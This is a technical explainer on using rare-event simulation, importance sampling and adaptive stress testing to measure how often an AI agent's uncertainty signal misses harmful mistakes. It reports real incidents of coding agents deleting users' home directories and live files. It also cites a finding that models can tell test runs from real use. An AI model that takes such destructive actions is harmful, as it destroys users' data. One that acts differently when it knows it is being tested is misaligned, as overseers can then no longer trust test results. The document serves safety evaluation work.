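# Rare-event simulation and importance sampling for measuring how often uncertainty signals miss harmful mispredictions

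## What a miss rate is and why ordinary testing cannot measure it

Rare-event simulation is a set of methods for estimating the probability of events that ordinary testing almost never produces, such as a bridge failing in an earthquake. One of the main methods is importance sampling, which draws test cases from a deliberately skewed distribution and then corrects for the skew. Engineers use these methods on structures, aircraft and self-driving cars. In principle, the same methods can estimate how often an AI agent, a program in which a learned model plans and takes actions, makes a harmful mistake without any warning from its own measure of uncertainty.

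An agent that predicts what its actions will do can attach an uncertainty signal to each prediction, a number that should be high when the prediction may be wrong. The signal can come from asking the model how confident it is, from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or from the disagreement between several attempts at the same task. An alarm occurs when the signal exceeds a fixed threshold, and the agent can then stop or ask a person.

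An AI model can do harm by deleting a user's files. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had done this in Codex, the company's coding agent. According to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, reproduced in Willison (2026), in the most common case the model tried to point $HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary directory, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This mostly happened with full access switched on and no sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from real files.

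Suppose that before running such a command, the agent predicted that it would delete only temporary files, and gave that prediction an uncertainty of 0.05. The prediction was wrong and the command deleted other files, but no alarm went off because the uncertainty was below the alarm threshold of 0.5.

### The definition

A harmful misprediction is a case in which an agent wrongly predicts an action's consequences and the action does harm. If an agent expects to delete ten temporary files and deletes twelve, its prediction is wrong but the error is harmless. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for cars: overlooking a pedestrian can be catastrophic, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change the car's behaviour.

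A missed misprediction is a harmful misprediction that raised no alarm. The miss rate, written m, is the share of harmful mispredictions in deployment that raise no alarm:

m = P(harm and no alarm) / P(harm)

Here, "harm" means a harmful misprediction. The probabilities are over the deployment distribution, meaning how often situations and random events occur in real use. Engineers who build safety monitors use a closely related quantity called the false-negative rate, and in machine learning 1 − m is the recall of the alarm.

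The miss rate m is defined in deployment, but monitor developers usually compute false-negative rates on test sets built for the purpose. Ferreira and colleagues describe how developers merge two image collections, add artificial noise or fog to clean pictures, or run an attack on the model. The resulting false-negative rate is correct for that mixture, but it may be far from m unless the mixture resembles real use.

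The miss rate m also depends on the alarm threshold. An alarm that sounds at every action has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so m is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. It is 0.5 for a signal no better than chance and 1.0 for a perfect one. But two signals with the same AUROC can have very different miss rates. Suppose two signals each have an AUROC of 0.85 and a threshold set so that 5% of good predictions trigger an alarm. If the first signal's scores for good and bad predictions form two bell curves of equal width, it misses about 57% of the bad predictions. If the second scores 85% of the bad predictions above every good one and the other 15% below every good one, it misses 15%.

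Timing is a further complication, because a warning about an irreversible action, such as a deletion, is useful only before the agent acts. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty signals on agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web. The agents' stated confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.85 once they had finished, but halfway through, no signal tested got above 0.60.

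If an alarm stops the agent, the harm never happens, so a tester who counts only harmful actions that were completed will find that almost none of them raised an alarm. To measure m correctly, the tester has to log the alarm and let the action run anyway, in a sandbox, to see what it would have done.

### The cost of counting

Both the numerator and the denominator of the miss rate are small probabilities. Suppose that one episode (one complete run of the agent on one task) in 10,000 contains a harmful misprediction, and that a fifth of those episodes raise no alarm. The denominator is then 1 in 10,000, the numerator is 1 in 50,000, and the miss rate is 0.2. A few hundred tests could measure this rate accurately, but only if every test contained a harmful misprediction.

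The obvious procedure is direct sampling, which statisticians also call plain Monte Carlo. The tester draws N episodes from the deployment distribution, runs the agent on each, and counts. For a single event of probability P, the estimate is the share of episodes in which the event occurred. It is unbiased, and its variance is P(1 − P)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative error:

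relative error = √((1 − P) / (NP))

For small P, the relative error is close to 1/√(NP), where NP is the expected number of events. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many events occur. A hundred events give a relative error of about 10%, and halving the error takes four hundred. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, point out that direct sampling has the advantage that its accuracy does not depend on how many random quantities go into an episode or how irregularly the failures are distributed among them. Its only serious drawback is the number of runs it needs, about 1/(P × error²).

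The miss rate is a ratio of two such probabilities, and its error follows a similar rule. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derived the large-sample variance of an estimated recall, and since m is 1 minus the recall, the formula carries over unchanged:

variance of the estimated m = m(1 − m) / (N × frequency of harm)

The bottom of this fraction is again a count, the expected number of harmful cases. Now take m = 0.2 and harm in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and ask for a standard error of 0.04:

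harmful cases needed = 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.04² = 100

episodes needed = 100 / 0.0001 = 1,000,000

Running a million episodes narrows the miss rate to roughly between 0.12 and 0.28. About 999,900 of those episodes contribute nothing to the estimate, because they contain no harmful misprediction for the signal to catch or miss.

A better signal misses less often, so direct sampling needs more episodes to measure its miss rate, m. The table gives the number needed for a standard error of one fifth of m.

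| Frequency of harm | m = 0.2 | m = 0.05 | m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 475,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 4.75 million | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 475 million | 2.5 billion |

If a developer improves the signal so that it misses one harmful case in a hundred instead of one in five, measuring the new miss rate with the same relative precision takes about 25 times as many episodes.

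A million episodes at one minute each would occupy one machine for almost two years, though a well-funded laboratory could divide them among many machines. Deciding whether an episode caused harm can be more expensive than running it. A script can detect deleted files by comparing the disk before and after, but a person may have to inspect and label a misleading email or a bad change to a database. Marchant and Rubinstein built their method on the assumption that such labels cost far more than the computing.

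Testing on a smaller budget can also be misleading. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no harmful mispredictions, which makes the estimate zero divided by zero. With 30,000 episodes, the tester should expect three harmful mispredictions. If exactly three occur and the true miss rate is 0.2, the chance that all three raised an alarm is 51%. The tester would then report a miss rate of zero, and the variance formula, with the estimate in place of m, would also give a standard error of zero.

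*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes a similar case in simulations of an automated vehicle under several traffic rules. Direct sampling gave a reasonable estimate for the rule the vehicle broke most often, but it found none of the rarer violations and so estimated their probability as 0%.

Collecting incidents from the news does not help with the rate either. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 deletions as extremely rare, "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. That count cannot be turned into a rate without knowing the total it came from, and it does not show whether any alarm was raised. Incidents are more useful for showing how varied the failures are. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent clearing out an old test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions,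 which are folders that point to other places on the disk. The clean-up followed the pointers and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a test correctly recognised the home directory as dangerous to delete, but its clean-up step then deleted it because both steps used the same variable name. A tester who knew only about the $HOME error would not have thought to look for either failure.

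### Finding failures is a different task from estimating their probability

People who validate aircraft and vehicles found long ago that direct sampling takes too many trials when failures are rare, and they now have many methods for dealing with such failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that these methods perform. All three start from a simulator in which the tester can choose the disturbances, which are the things the environment does to the system, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping out.

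- Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability under a model of the real environment.
- Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all the failing sequences.

Corso and colleagues note that acceptance and certification depend on the probability estimate. Estimating this probability is also the only one of these tasks that is directly relevant to m.

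A single failure shows that the probability of failure is above zero and little else. The probability of the most likely failure gives a lower bound, but this bound can be far below the true probability. Suppose one system fails in exactly one sequence of events, which has a probability of one in a million. A second system fails in that same sequence and also in 99,000 others, each with a probability of one in a billion. A perfect search for the most likely failure returns the same sequence for both systems, yet the second fails a hundred times as often, once in 10,000 runs.

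Finding many failures also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of how likely failure is. The traffic-rule study also tried a method that gradually learns to sample more failures. For one rule, the number of failures rose during learning while the estimated failure probability fell. The study attributes this to the method concentrating on a small set of unlikely failures and neglecting the rest.

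The problem is worse for a miss rate, because a successful search for harmful mispredictions without an alarm returns only misses, whatever the true miss rate m is. Developers can use these cases to repair the signal. To estimate m, the tester also needs to know how probable each case is in deployment, how likely the search was to produce it, and how often harmful mispredictions occur with an alarm.

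### What published work has tested

No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure on an agent's uncertainty signal, from searching for missed mispredictions to computing a weighted estimate of m. Researchers have tested the parts separately, mostly to estimate a system's failure probability rather than the miss rate of a signal that monitors it.

The search step has been studied the longest. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to find the most likely routes to a near collision between aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, came closer to this report's subject by testing a predictor. Their search found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods. It was meant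 to help developers fix problems before deployment, and it did not measure how often an uncertainty signal would have caught them.

Reweighting has also worked well for estimating quantities of the same form as m. Marchant and Rubinstein used weighted samples to estimate recall and similar measures for classifiers, and their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven test cases. However, they sampled from a fixed pool of unlabeled items, whereas an agent's episodes unfold over many steps and the tester has to generate them.

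Perhaps the nearest precedent comes from statistics. *Signal Detection under Composite Hypotheses with Identical Distributions* (2025) uses importance sampling to estimate a missed-detection probability, which is how often a statistical detector misses a signal that is present. It reaches relative errors below 5% with 10,000 simulation rounds. But the experimenters inserted the signal themselves and knew the exact probability formulas for the data. A tester can't simply make an agent produce harmful mispredictions, so the sampling must also estimate P(harm).

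In robotics, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proves an upper limit on the probability that a runtime monitor misses a fault, without using rare-event sampling. The limit includes a term for the distance between two probability distributions, so it is looser when the distributions are further apart.

Research on the uncertainty of language-model agents has mostly measured things other than miss rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that most studies score only the final answer, using AUROC or calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success. In the paper's experiments, pooling all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only late. An average would hide a hundred harmful episodes in a million far more easily. Failures are also common in this literature. On Li and colleagues'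 three benchmarks, the agents got between half and two thirds of the questions wrong, so direct sampling was enough.

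## Stating the deployment distribution and the event to be counted

A miss rate depends on what counts as a case, which cases are harmful, which alarms are included, and how often each kind of situation comes up in real use. A tester should write all of this down before the first run, because changing any of it later can change the estimate more than a real improvement in the signal would.

### The unit

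Events can be counted per step (one action and the prediction attached to it), per episode or, for a car, per mile. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O’Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) estimated how often a self-driving car gets into danger per simulated run along two kilometres of highway. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's chat models misbehave per 100,000 replies.

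A signal's miss rate depends on whether misses are counted per step or per episode. Suppose a worthless signal goes off at random on 5% of steps. It misses 95% of harmful steps. But if any alarm during an episode counts, it misses only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of harmful 20-step episodes. It also raises a false alarm in 64% of harmless ones, so a tester who reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in the same unit will notice the problem.

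Repeated mistakes matter too. Suppose ten episodes contain harm. In eight of them, the agent makes one harmful deletion, and an alarm goes off in four of those eight. In each of the other two, the agent makes the same mistaken deletion ten times, and the alarm goes off only on the tenth.

| Rule | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every harmful step | 22 of 28 | 0.79 |
| Count episodes, any alarm will do | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
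| Count episodes, alarm must come on the first harmful step | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

The third rule seems to fit deletions best, since the files are gone by the tenth deletion. However, it gives no credit for a useful warning at an earlier step. The running example below uses this rule.

### The harm rule and the threshold

Whether an error counts as harmful depends partly on how much of the system the label covers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of car-safety standards and of methods for finding dangerous driving scenarios, gives the example of a camera that fails to detect the car in front in one frame because of sudden glare. The software that tracks objects from frame to frame will very likely fill the gap, so nothing happens. A tester would count a failure here when labelling single frames, but not when labelling the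 behaviour of the whole vehicle. Similarly, an agent's wrong prediction that a command is safe does no harm if the operating system refuses the command.

Driving studies often count a stand-in for harm. O'Kelly and colleagues called a run dangerous if the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept going as they were, fell below a threshold. In their largest set of direct samples, raising the threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds multiplied the estimated probability of danger by 150. They measured from the centre of the car, which gives sideswipes a shorter time than front or rear collisions, so sideswipes made up many of the dangerous runs at low thresholds.

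Writing the rule formally can avoid such surprises. Corso and colleagues give the example that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Applying this rule takes no judgement. A comparable rule for a file-handling agent might be that an episode is harmful if a command deletes or overwrites a file that the agent predicted it would leave alone, and no backup of that file exists.

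The alarm threshold also has to stay fixed. If a tester looks at the missed cases and lowers the threshold until half of them raise an alarm, the measured miss rate halves, but the new threshold may do worse on cases the tester hasn't seen. The model's version, instructions, tools and sampling settings need to stay fixed for the same reason.

Keeping everything fixed is difficult in practice. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, improved their method before looking at the outcomes, and then corrected two errors after looking. The p-value for their comparison with a set of deliberately difficult prompts was 0.135 for the registered version, 0.006 after the improvement, and 0.047 after the corrections. They report all three versions and describe the last as not confirmatory.

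### Three sources of randomness

Two runs of an agent can differ because the situations differ, because the environment responds differently, or because the agent samples a different output. The situation includes the user's request and the files on the disk. The environment's behaviour includes network failures, the user's later replies and changes that other programs make while the agent works. The deployment distribution covers all three:

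p(episode) = p(s) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) × p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here, s is the situation, aₜ is the agent's action at step t, oₜ is the environment's response, and hₜ is everything that happened before step t. The tester can sample the action terms correctly by running the agent with its deployed settings. The other terms describe the world, and the tester has to estimate them. In the usual set-up for vehicle testing, by contrast, Corso and colleagues assume a fixed system and put all the randomness into the disturbances.

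A test that varies only one source can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several language models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Wording also had a large effect. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%.

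The uncertainty signal can be random. If it comes from disagreement between several sampled attempts, the same misprediction may raise an alarm on one run and not on the next. The miss rate also averages over this randomness, so the tester shouldn't rerun the signal on a case until it gives the expected result.

### Fitting the distribution to records

O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the behaviour of other drivers from NGSIM, a public collection of highway traffic recordings from the US Department of Transportation. They trained one neural network to choose a driver's actions and a second to tell those actions from recorded ones, so that the first learned to drive like the people in the recordings. They trained several of these imitators, then fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in the imitators' last layer. Each set of weights drawn from this distribution defines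 a new simulated driver, and the distribution also shows how typical that driver is.

O'Kelly and colleagues assumed that each car began 80 to 120 metres along the road at 10 to 20 metres per second, with values near the middle of each range more likely. The recordings contained no self-driving cars, so they could not show whether people drive differently around one. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that the underlying distribution can be estimated.

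For a software agent, the closest equivalent to recorded traffic is a usage log. Williams and colleagues picked random points in conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to the user's latest message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted misbehaviour. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

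Logs can also leave out the most relevant cases. The chat data in that study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex. A tester could not use these data to estimate how often an agent deletes the wrong files.

People outside the company have less data. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute for private logs. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but the result applies to chat, and the study did not test a public substitute for agent logs.

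A tester without logs can write a task mix, a list of situations with an estimated share of use for each. Vehicle engineers do something similar when they define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. An agent's domain might be coding tasks on Linux with write access to one project folder. Zhang and colleagues knew of no method that defines such a domain completely, so some real situations will probably fall outside any list.

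The environment's responses are the hardest part to reproduce. An unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems, and rebuilding the exact state of files and services from a log is often impractical. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tool responses for about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against the same test, and a simulator that looks right on ordinary runs may still get rare ones wrong.

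### The running example

An agent that manages files might face three kinds of situation. Most requests are routine. Some are ambiguous, such as "clear out the old builds" when several folders fit the description. A few involve stale state, meaning that another program or person has changed the files since the agent last checked them. The uncertainty signal does worst on these, because the agent is reasoning confidently from outdated information. All numbers in this example are invented.

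| Situation | Share of use | Probability of harm | Share of harm missed | Harm per 10,000 episodes | Missed per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Ambiguous | 0.9% | 0.02 | 30% | 1.80 | 0.540 |
| Stale state | 0.1% | 0.3 | 80% | 3.00 | 2.400 |
| Total | 100% | | | 5.79 | 3.039 |

Harm occurs in 5.79 of every 10,000 episodes, and the miss rate is 3.039 / 5.79 = 0.525. This is the average of the three miss rates weighted by share of harm. Weighting them by share of use would incorrectly give 0.10, because stale state causes 52% of the harm but accounts for only one episode in a thousand.

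### What a wrong distribution does

Suppose that stale state really accounts for 0.2% of use and routine tasks for 98.9%, while the agent, the signal and the simulator stay the same. Harm then occurs in 8.79 of every 10,000 episodes, the signal misses 5.44 of those, and the true miss rate is 0.62.

A tester who still assumes the old shares and simulates a million episodes will find about 579 harmful ones and report a miss rate of 0.525, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.57 that excludes the true value. Simulating a hundred million episodes narrows the interval to between 0.521 and 0.529 but doesn't reduce the error caused by the wrong shares. The tester can't detect this error from the simulated runs, because they all use those shares.

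Estimating the share of episodes with stale state from real logs takes fairly little effort, since stale state is much more common than harm and nobody has to wait for a file to disappear. A script can compare the time of each file's last change with the time the agent last read it. If 10 of 10,000 logged episodes involve stale state, the 95% interval for its share runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Uncertainty about this share alone could then put the miss rate anywhere from 0.43 to 0.61. With 40 in 40,000, the range shrinks to roughly 0.48 to 0.57. Sorting more logs may therefore be a better use of money than running more simulations.

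### Simulators that behave unlike the real environment

Even with the right share of each situation, a simulator can get the harm within a situation wrong. Researchers have studied this most closely for simulated users, which are language models that play the customer in tests of customer-service agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. People were often terse and left out details, while the simulators tended to be polite and give all the details at once. Of the people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

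In the running example, an overly helpful simulated user would make some ambiguous requests clearer. If half of the ambiguous requests became routine, harm would fall from 5.79 to 4.89 per 10,000 episodes, but the miss rate would rise from 0.525 to 0.57. The agent would look safer, and the signal would look worse because the simulator removed cases the signal handles fairly well.

A single correction factor is unlikely to fix this. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Switching the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

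The agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the runs from real use. For runs that continued real conversations, the rate was much closer to 5.4%, which is a good reason to build test cases from logs where possible.

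A tester can check a simulator by running the deployed agent through it and comparing the results with what the agent did in real use. This isolates the simulator's error from any change in how people use the product. Williams and colleagues did this after their worst forecast, which concerned a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, their largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

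A small random sample of real episodes cannot check the harm rate directly, because in the running example 500 episodes would contain only 0.3 harmful cases on average. The tester can still use the sample to check whether tools fail and alarms go off about as often as in the simulator. To get harmful cases, the tester can set up stale state on purpose, using real tools on a disposable machine. A hundred such episodes should produce about 30 harmful ones, enough to measure the 80% miss rate with a standard error of 7 percentage points. For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend having real people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases.

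### Judges that mislabel harm

When a script can't recognise harm, testers often use a language model as the judge. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it labels harmless. If θ is the true frequency of harm, then

share labelled harmful = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

In 10,000 episodes of the running example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 correctly labels 5.2 as harmful and wrongly labels another 100 as harmful. If the alarm goes off on 5% of harmless steps, 95% of the wrongly labelled episodes look like misses, and the measured miss rate is 0.93 instead of 0.525. Even if the judge were wrong about only one harmless episode in 10,000, the measured miss rate would be 0.59.

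There is a standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend together with a confidence interval:

θ = (share labelled harmful + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have also labelled. This works well for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge gives a positive label to 30% of the cases, about 200 human labels make the interval narrower than 0.1. The method is much less useful when harm affects six episodes in 10,000. If the tester in the running example estimates the specificity as 0.989 when it is really 0.99, the corrected frequency of harm is negative. Measuring the specificity to within 0.0001 would take about a million human labels.

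A more practical approach is to have people check every case the judge labels harmful, which is about 105 cases per 10,000 episodes in the running example. This removes the false positives but doesn't recover the harmful cases the judge missed, which are far too rare among the remaining cases for a small random sample to find. To estimate how often the judge misses harm, the tester can give it a few hundred known harmful cases and count how many it labels harmful.

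This count should be made separately for cases with and without an alarm, because a judge built on a model similar to the agent's may well miss the same mistakes as the agent. If the judge detects 95% of the harm that raised an alarm but only 70% of the harm that didn't, the measured miss rate falls from 0.525 to 0.45, even after people have removed every case it wrongly labelled harmful.

The choice of cases for people to label also limits which corrections are valid. The methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assume that people label a random subset, chosen without regard to the human's or the judge's label. Checking only the cases that the judge labels harmful breaks this assumption.

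Scripts are not always right either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a script compared the final state of the database with the expected one. Users judged that 71% of the interactions it marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The users may have been wrong about some of these, for instance if they did not know the company's policy. But a disagreement this large is a good reason to read a sample of cases before trusting either label.

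### Drift after release

The deployment distribution can change once people start using the agent. They may give it harder tasks as they come to trust it, or connect it to new tools. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest that the most recent logs may be a better guide than a longer history.

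In the running example, stale state could double from 0.1% to 0.2% of use just because people start running two agents in the same folder. Suppose the developer sorts 10,000 logged episodes each month and investigates if 17 or more involve stale state. This would catch the doubling about 78% of the time in the first month, with a false alert in about 3% of ordinary months. If only the shares have changed, the developer can update them in the table and get the new miss rate, 0.62, without running any tests. If the agent, its tools or the kinds of stale state have changed too, the developer needs to remeasure the harm and miss rates within each situation.

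The logs also allow a partial check on harm, because they include harm that the alarm missed, though not harm that it prevented. The original table predicts about 30 missed cases in 100,000 episodes, and the table with doubled stale state predicts 54. The developer can tell these apart if there is a way to find the damage without the alarm, such as comparing the disk before and after.

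## Searching for harmful mispredictions that raise no alarm

In the running example, only about three episodes in 10,000 contain a missed misprediction. A developer who wants to see these cases can search for them with adaptive stress testing. In this method, a learning program controls the environment and is rewarded for making the system fail through the most likely events it can find. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision avoidance, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

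### How adaptive stress testing works

The tester needs a simulator that contains both the system and its environment. The search then chooses the disturbances. For a file-handling agent, a disturbance might be a network failure, a vague reply from the user or another program saving a file. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, ask for only three functions from the simulator:

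- Initialise puts the simulation in a starting state.
- Step applies one disturbance, lets the system respond, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the system has failed.
- A terminal test checks whether the run is over, either because the system failed or because time ran out.

Writing xₜ for the disturbance at step t, the aim is to

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided that the run ends in failure

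This is a sequential decision problem, because an early disturbance may only pay off several steps later. Reinforcement learning handles such problems by trying many runs and learning which choices lead to the highest total reward. Rewards add up while probabilities multiply, so the reward uses logarithms:

| Situation after a step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system has failed | 0 |
| Time has run out without a failure | −α − β × distance to failure |
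| The run continues | log p(xₜ) |

The penalty α is so large that any failing run scores higher than any run without a failure. Among failing runs, the most probable one has the highest total. The distance term gives partial credit for near misses, which helps the search before it has found its first failure. As written, the reward omits log p for the last disturbance of a failing run, so the search could make that disturbance arbitrarily unlikely without lowering the total. A tester can prevent this by including log p for that step too.

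The search returns to a promising point by repeating the disturbances that led there. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore require that the same disturbances always produce the same run. A language-model agent that samples its outputs meets this requirement only if the tester also fixes the random seed, the number that determines the agent's random draws.

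### Tree search and neural networks

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance. In each round it follows a path down the tree, adds a new disturbance, finishes the run with random ones, and uses the total reward to update every branch on the path. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to that branch, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried. If there are infinitely many possible disturbances, the search also has to limit how many it considers. In their tests of a flight-path predictor, Moss and colleagues let the number of branches at a fork grow as 10 × N^0.3, which gives about 40 branches after 100 visits and 80 after 1,000.

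The main alternative is deep reinforcement learning. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for the next disturbance, and the program draws one from that distribution. After each batch of runs, the program adjusts the network to make the better disturbances more likely. Koren and Kochenderfer trained one network to cover a range of starting conditions, such as a car starting 26 to 44 metres from a crossing. They drew the starting conditions uniformly and applied no penalty for an unusual start. When testing an agent, the tester should add log p(s) to the reward, where s is the situation. In the running example, this would subtract 6.9 for stale state and only 0.01 for a routine request.

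In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) compared the two solvers on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. They used a simple driving program that they knew to be unsafe because it ignores people who haven't yet stepped onto the road. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. A reward closer to zero means a more probable collision.

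| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Neural network: simulator steps | Neural network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural network found a more probable collision than the tree search every time, even after the researchers removed leftover sensor noise from the tree search's results. Its speed advantage is less clear. The paper reports that the network needed less than 1% of the tree search's steps, but it needed 43% with one pedestrian 4 metres away. The tree-search figures are also 100 times the average for a single run, a margin the researchers added for confidence in the result. In the 4-metre scenario, a single tree search hit a pedestrian after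 about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the network needed.

The reward in this study replaced log-probability with a penalty of ln(1 + M) per step, where M is the distance from the expected disturbance, measured in standard deviations when there is a single quantity. Suppose one run needs a single disturbance of three standard deviations, and another needs three disturbances of one standard deviation each. The penalty is 1.4 for the first run and 2.1 for the second, so the first scores better, even though the second is about 20 times as likely under a normal distribution. Koren and Kochenderfer used M itself as the penalty, which gives the two runs equal scores. A tester who can list an agent's disturbances and estimate their probabilities should use the logarithms of those probabilities instead.

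### Changing the target to harm without an alarm

To search for missed mispredictions, the tester changes the definition of failure. A run now fails only if it contains a harmful misprediction and the uncertainty signal is below the threshold on the first harmful step. The distance to failure then needs two parts:

penalty at the end = −α − β₁ × harm margin − β₂ × alarm margin

For the file-handling agent, the harm margin could be 0 if the agent destroyed a file it had predicted it would leave alone and no backup exists, 0.5 if it destroyed such a file but a backup exists, and 1 if it touched no such file. The alarm margin is how far the signal exceeded the threshold on the first harmful step. It is 0 if the signal stayed below the threshold or there was no harm.

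Without an alarm margin, a harmful run with a signal of 0.51 scores the same as one with a signal of 0.95, even though the first is much closer to raising no alarm, so the score can't guide the search toward missed alarms. If the harm margin is left out, the search can settle on routine tasks, where the signal is low because nothing is wrong. The weights also matter. Moss and colleagues multiplied their distance term by 100 to bring it into the same range as the log-probabilities, which would otherwise have dominated it.

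No published search appears to have looked for harmful mispredictions made with low uncertainty. The closest is in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models that drive a simulated car, land a simulated spacecraft on the moon or steer a robot. In the driving case, a tree search changed the description of a frozen scene given to the model, for instance by hiding the speed readings, adding noise or reordering the details. The model then chose an action five times. The search could maximise either the disagreement among the five choices or the average penalty for the chosen actions, but it did not look for high penalties with little disagreement.

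Chakraborty and colleagues name the relevant case, a planner that consistently chooses actions leading to a critical failure. A search for this case could reward a high penalty combined with five identical choices. It would also need a probability for each disturbance, because their reward subtracts the same amount for each sensor removed, however rarely that sensor fails.

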